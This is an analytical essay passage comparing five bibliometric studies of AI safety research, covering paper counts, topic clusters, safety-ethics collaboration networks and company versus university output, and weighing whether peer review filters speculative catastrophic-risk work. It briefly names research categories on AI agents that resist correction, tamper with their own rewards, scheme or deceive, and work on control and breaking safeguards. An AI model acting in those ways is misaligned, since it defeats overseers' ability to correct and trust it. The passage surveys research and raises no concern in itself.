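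The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The state of global AI safety research* counted about 30,000 articles on AI safety from 2017 to 2022. That was less than 2 per cent of AI research, according to DailyAI's *Just 2% of AI research is looking at safety* (2024). The Observatory's update, *Still a drop in the bucket*, reported an especially large rise in 2023. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* noted that the definition of AI safety was broad. The main clusters included gender bias, algorithmic fairness and the poisoning of training data, so research on catastrophic risk must have been well below 2 per cent.

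Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, read fewer papers more closely. They searched Web of Science and Scopus, two large indexes of mostly peer-reviewed work, for papers that combined terms for AI with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". The search ended on 1 November 2023, the day the Bletchley summit opened. They also followed citations to and from 11 influential papers. After screening 2,783 records, they kept 383 and sorted them into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data, and the smallest with undesirable behaviour, such as agents that resist correction or tamper with their own rewards. The few papers on existential risk were in this smallest group.

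Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is much broader than existential risk and continues a long tradition of safety engineering. This result is partly due to their search terms. Statisticians have worked for decades on "robust" methods, which tolerate bad data, so a search for that word will find many of them. The dispute is over whether a classifier that copes with mislabelled photographs belongs to AI safety.

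Silva and Oduro used a much narrower definition, close to that of the companies' safety frameworks, and put most work on robustness in a separate class. They had language models classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers accepted at ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5 per cent of that year's papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4 per cent). Nearly three-quarters of the 2,182 safety papers from all six years were about interpretability, attempts to break models' safeguards, or training models to behave well. Only 28 were mainly about scheming and deception, dangerous-capability evaluations, control or biological risk.

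Eight safety abstracts mentioned race, and none named Black communities. Silva and Oduro concede that their definitions put most work on racial bias in the ethics class, so they also checked the vocabulary of all 254 race-focused papers, regardless of class. Only three described racial harm in terms of safety. This check is more convincing than the count of safety papers. It shows that work on race and work on safety use separate vocabularies, but not that anyone separated them on purpose.

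Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied who works with whom. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences and used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 on safety or ethics. They scored each paper by how many of its keywords came from the safety list, and each author by the scores of their papers. Among authors with at least two papers, they report that 83.1 per cent of collaborations were between two safety researchers or two ethics researchers.

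Some of their other results show less separation between the two camps than that figure suggests. They classed 51 per cent of these authors as mixed, so people who had published only on safety or only on ethics were a minority. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors lie on 58 per cent of the shortest paths between the camps. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9 per cent, so most of this concentration comes from the general shape of the network. The best evidence of a gap is more modest. They found that 16.9 per cent of safety-ethics pairs could reach each other through co-authors within five steps, compared with 21.5 per cent under random labels.

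Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, compared companies with universities. They classed 1,178 of 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 as research on safety and reliability. They divided credit by authorship, so OpenAI would get half of a paper if it employed two of the four authors. By this measure, safety made up 16 per cent of the output of five companies, against 12 per cent at six American universities. The companies' papers on generative AI averaged 78 citations, against 22 for the universities' papers.

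The companies concentrated on alignment and testing, while the universities did most of the work on bias. Both groups largely neglected what happens once customers use a model. For instance, Strauss and colleagues found 53 university papers and eight company papers on misinformation. They blame commercial incentives and a philosophy of existential risk, which they say spread to universities through centres such as Stanford's HAI. Their counts do not test that claim, and HAI's programme gives it little support because it includes very little on catastrophic risk.

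| Study | What it counted | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging Technology Observatory | About 30,000 safety articles, 2017–2022 | Work not in English, and probably most policy reports |
| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | 383 safety papers, to November 2023 | Most preprints, company research, online forums |
| Silva and Oduro | 2,182 safety and 4,226 ethics papers, 2020–2025 | Preprints, journals, workshops, company reports, conference tracks for datasets and benchmarks |
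| Roytburg and Miller | 6,442 safety and ethics papers, 2020–2025 | Preprints, journals, company reports, the 2025 NeurIPS and ICML proceedings |
| Strauss and colleagues | 1,178 safety and reliability papers, 2020 to March 2025 | System cards (the reports companies issue with new models) and all but six universities |

These omissions matter a great deal for the university centres. Georgetown's report on automated AI research and the California report on frontier policy would probably not appear in any of the five datasets. Strauss and colleagues include most arXiv preprints but omit those from Oxford, Cambridge, Georgetown and Harvard, unless a co-author worked at one of the institutions they chose. None of the studies covers the papers at Oxford's ICML workshop as workshop papers. The conference studies also exclude law reviews and political science journals, so they cannot show how much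 work those disciplines have done on the subject.

*How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a rough idea of how much safety research depends on specialist organisations and their funders. Of the roughly 2,300 safety papers whose full text it examined, about 600 had a verified link to a safety organisation or funder on its list. Most of the others presumably came from people with ordinary academic or company jobs, though the list may have gaps.

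### Whether standards remove good questions or weak claims

A critic of academic standards could use these counts to argue that disciplines filter out speculative but important questions. Referees cannot check claims about systems that nobody has built, so they ask for a benchmark, a precedent or a dataset, and authors move to questions that have one. Defenders of the standards reply that a claim nobody can check may well be wrong, and that strict refereeing matters more when the subject is important. They add that if journals relaxed their rules for research on catastrophes, governments would receive many confident guesses presented as academic findings.

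The critics' best evidence comes from Silva and Oduro's figures. Nearly 94 per cent of the safety papers relied on automated metrics, and only two were mainly about control. But their count of 28 papers on catastrophic dangers is probably too low. They gave each paper only one main subject, so they might have classed a study of whether an attacker could extract weapons advice from a model as an attempt to break its safeguards. They also left out the benchmark tracks, where a new test of dangerous capabilities might well appear. And many researchers publish such work as preprints or company reports to avoid the delay of conference publication, so it may never have been submitted to conferences, let alone rejected.

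Some evidence also supports the defenders. The same conferences accepted nearly 38 times as many safety papers in 2025 as in 2020, so their referees are unlikely to have been hostile to the whole subject. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found papers on containing superintelligent systems even in the literature before November 2023, when such systems were highly speculative. Many of the papers on extreme behaviour used mathematical proofs or philosophical argument, which referees in those fields know how to check. Caputo's comparison between models and judges is also speculative, but lawyers accept reasoning by analogy, and a law journal published it.

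On this evidence, disciplines seem to select for familiar methods more than for familiar subjects. That supports part of the critics' case, because an urgent question may go unstudied until there is an accepted method for it. The studies by Roytburg and Miller and by Strauss and colleagues provide little evidence either way, since they measure who collaborates and what companies publish.

None of the five datasets includes rejected papers, so none can show whether the missing work was any good. ICLR, one of the conferences Silva and Oduro studied, publishes its reviews, including those of rejected papers. A researcher could collect the rejected submissions on scheming or loss of control and read the referees' reasons. Complaints about poor experiments would favour the defenders. If referees often praised the experiments but rejected the paper because they found the danger far-fetched, the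 critics would have a much stronger case.
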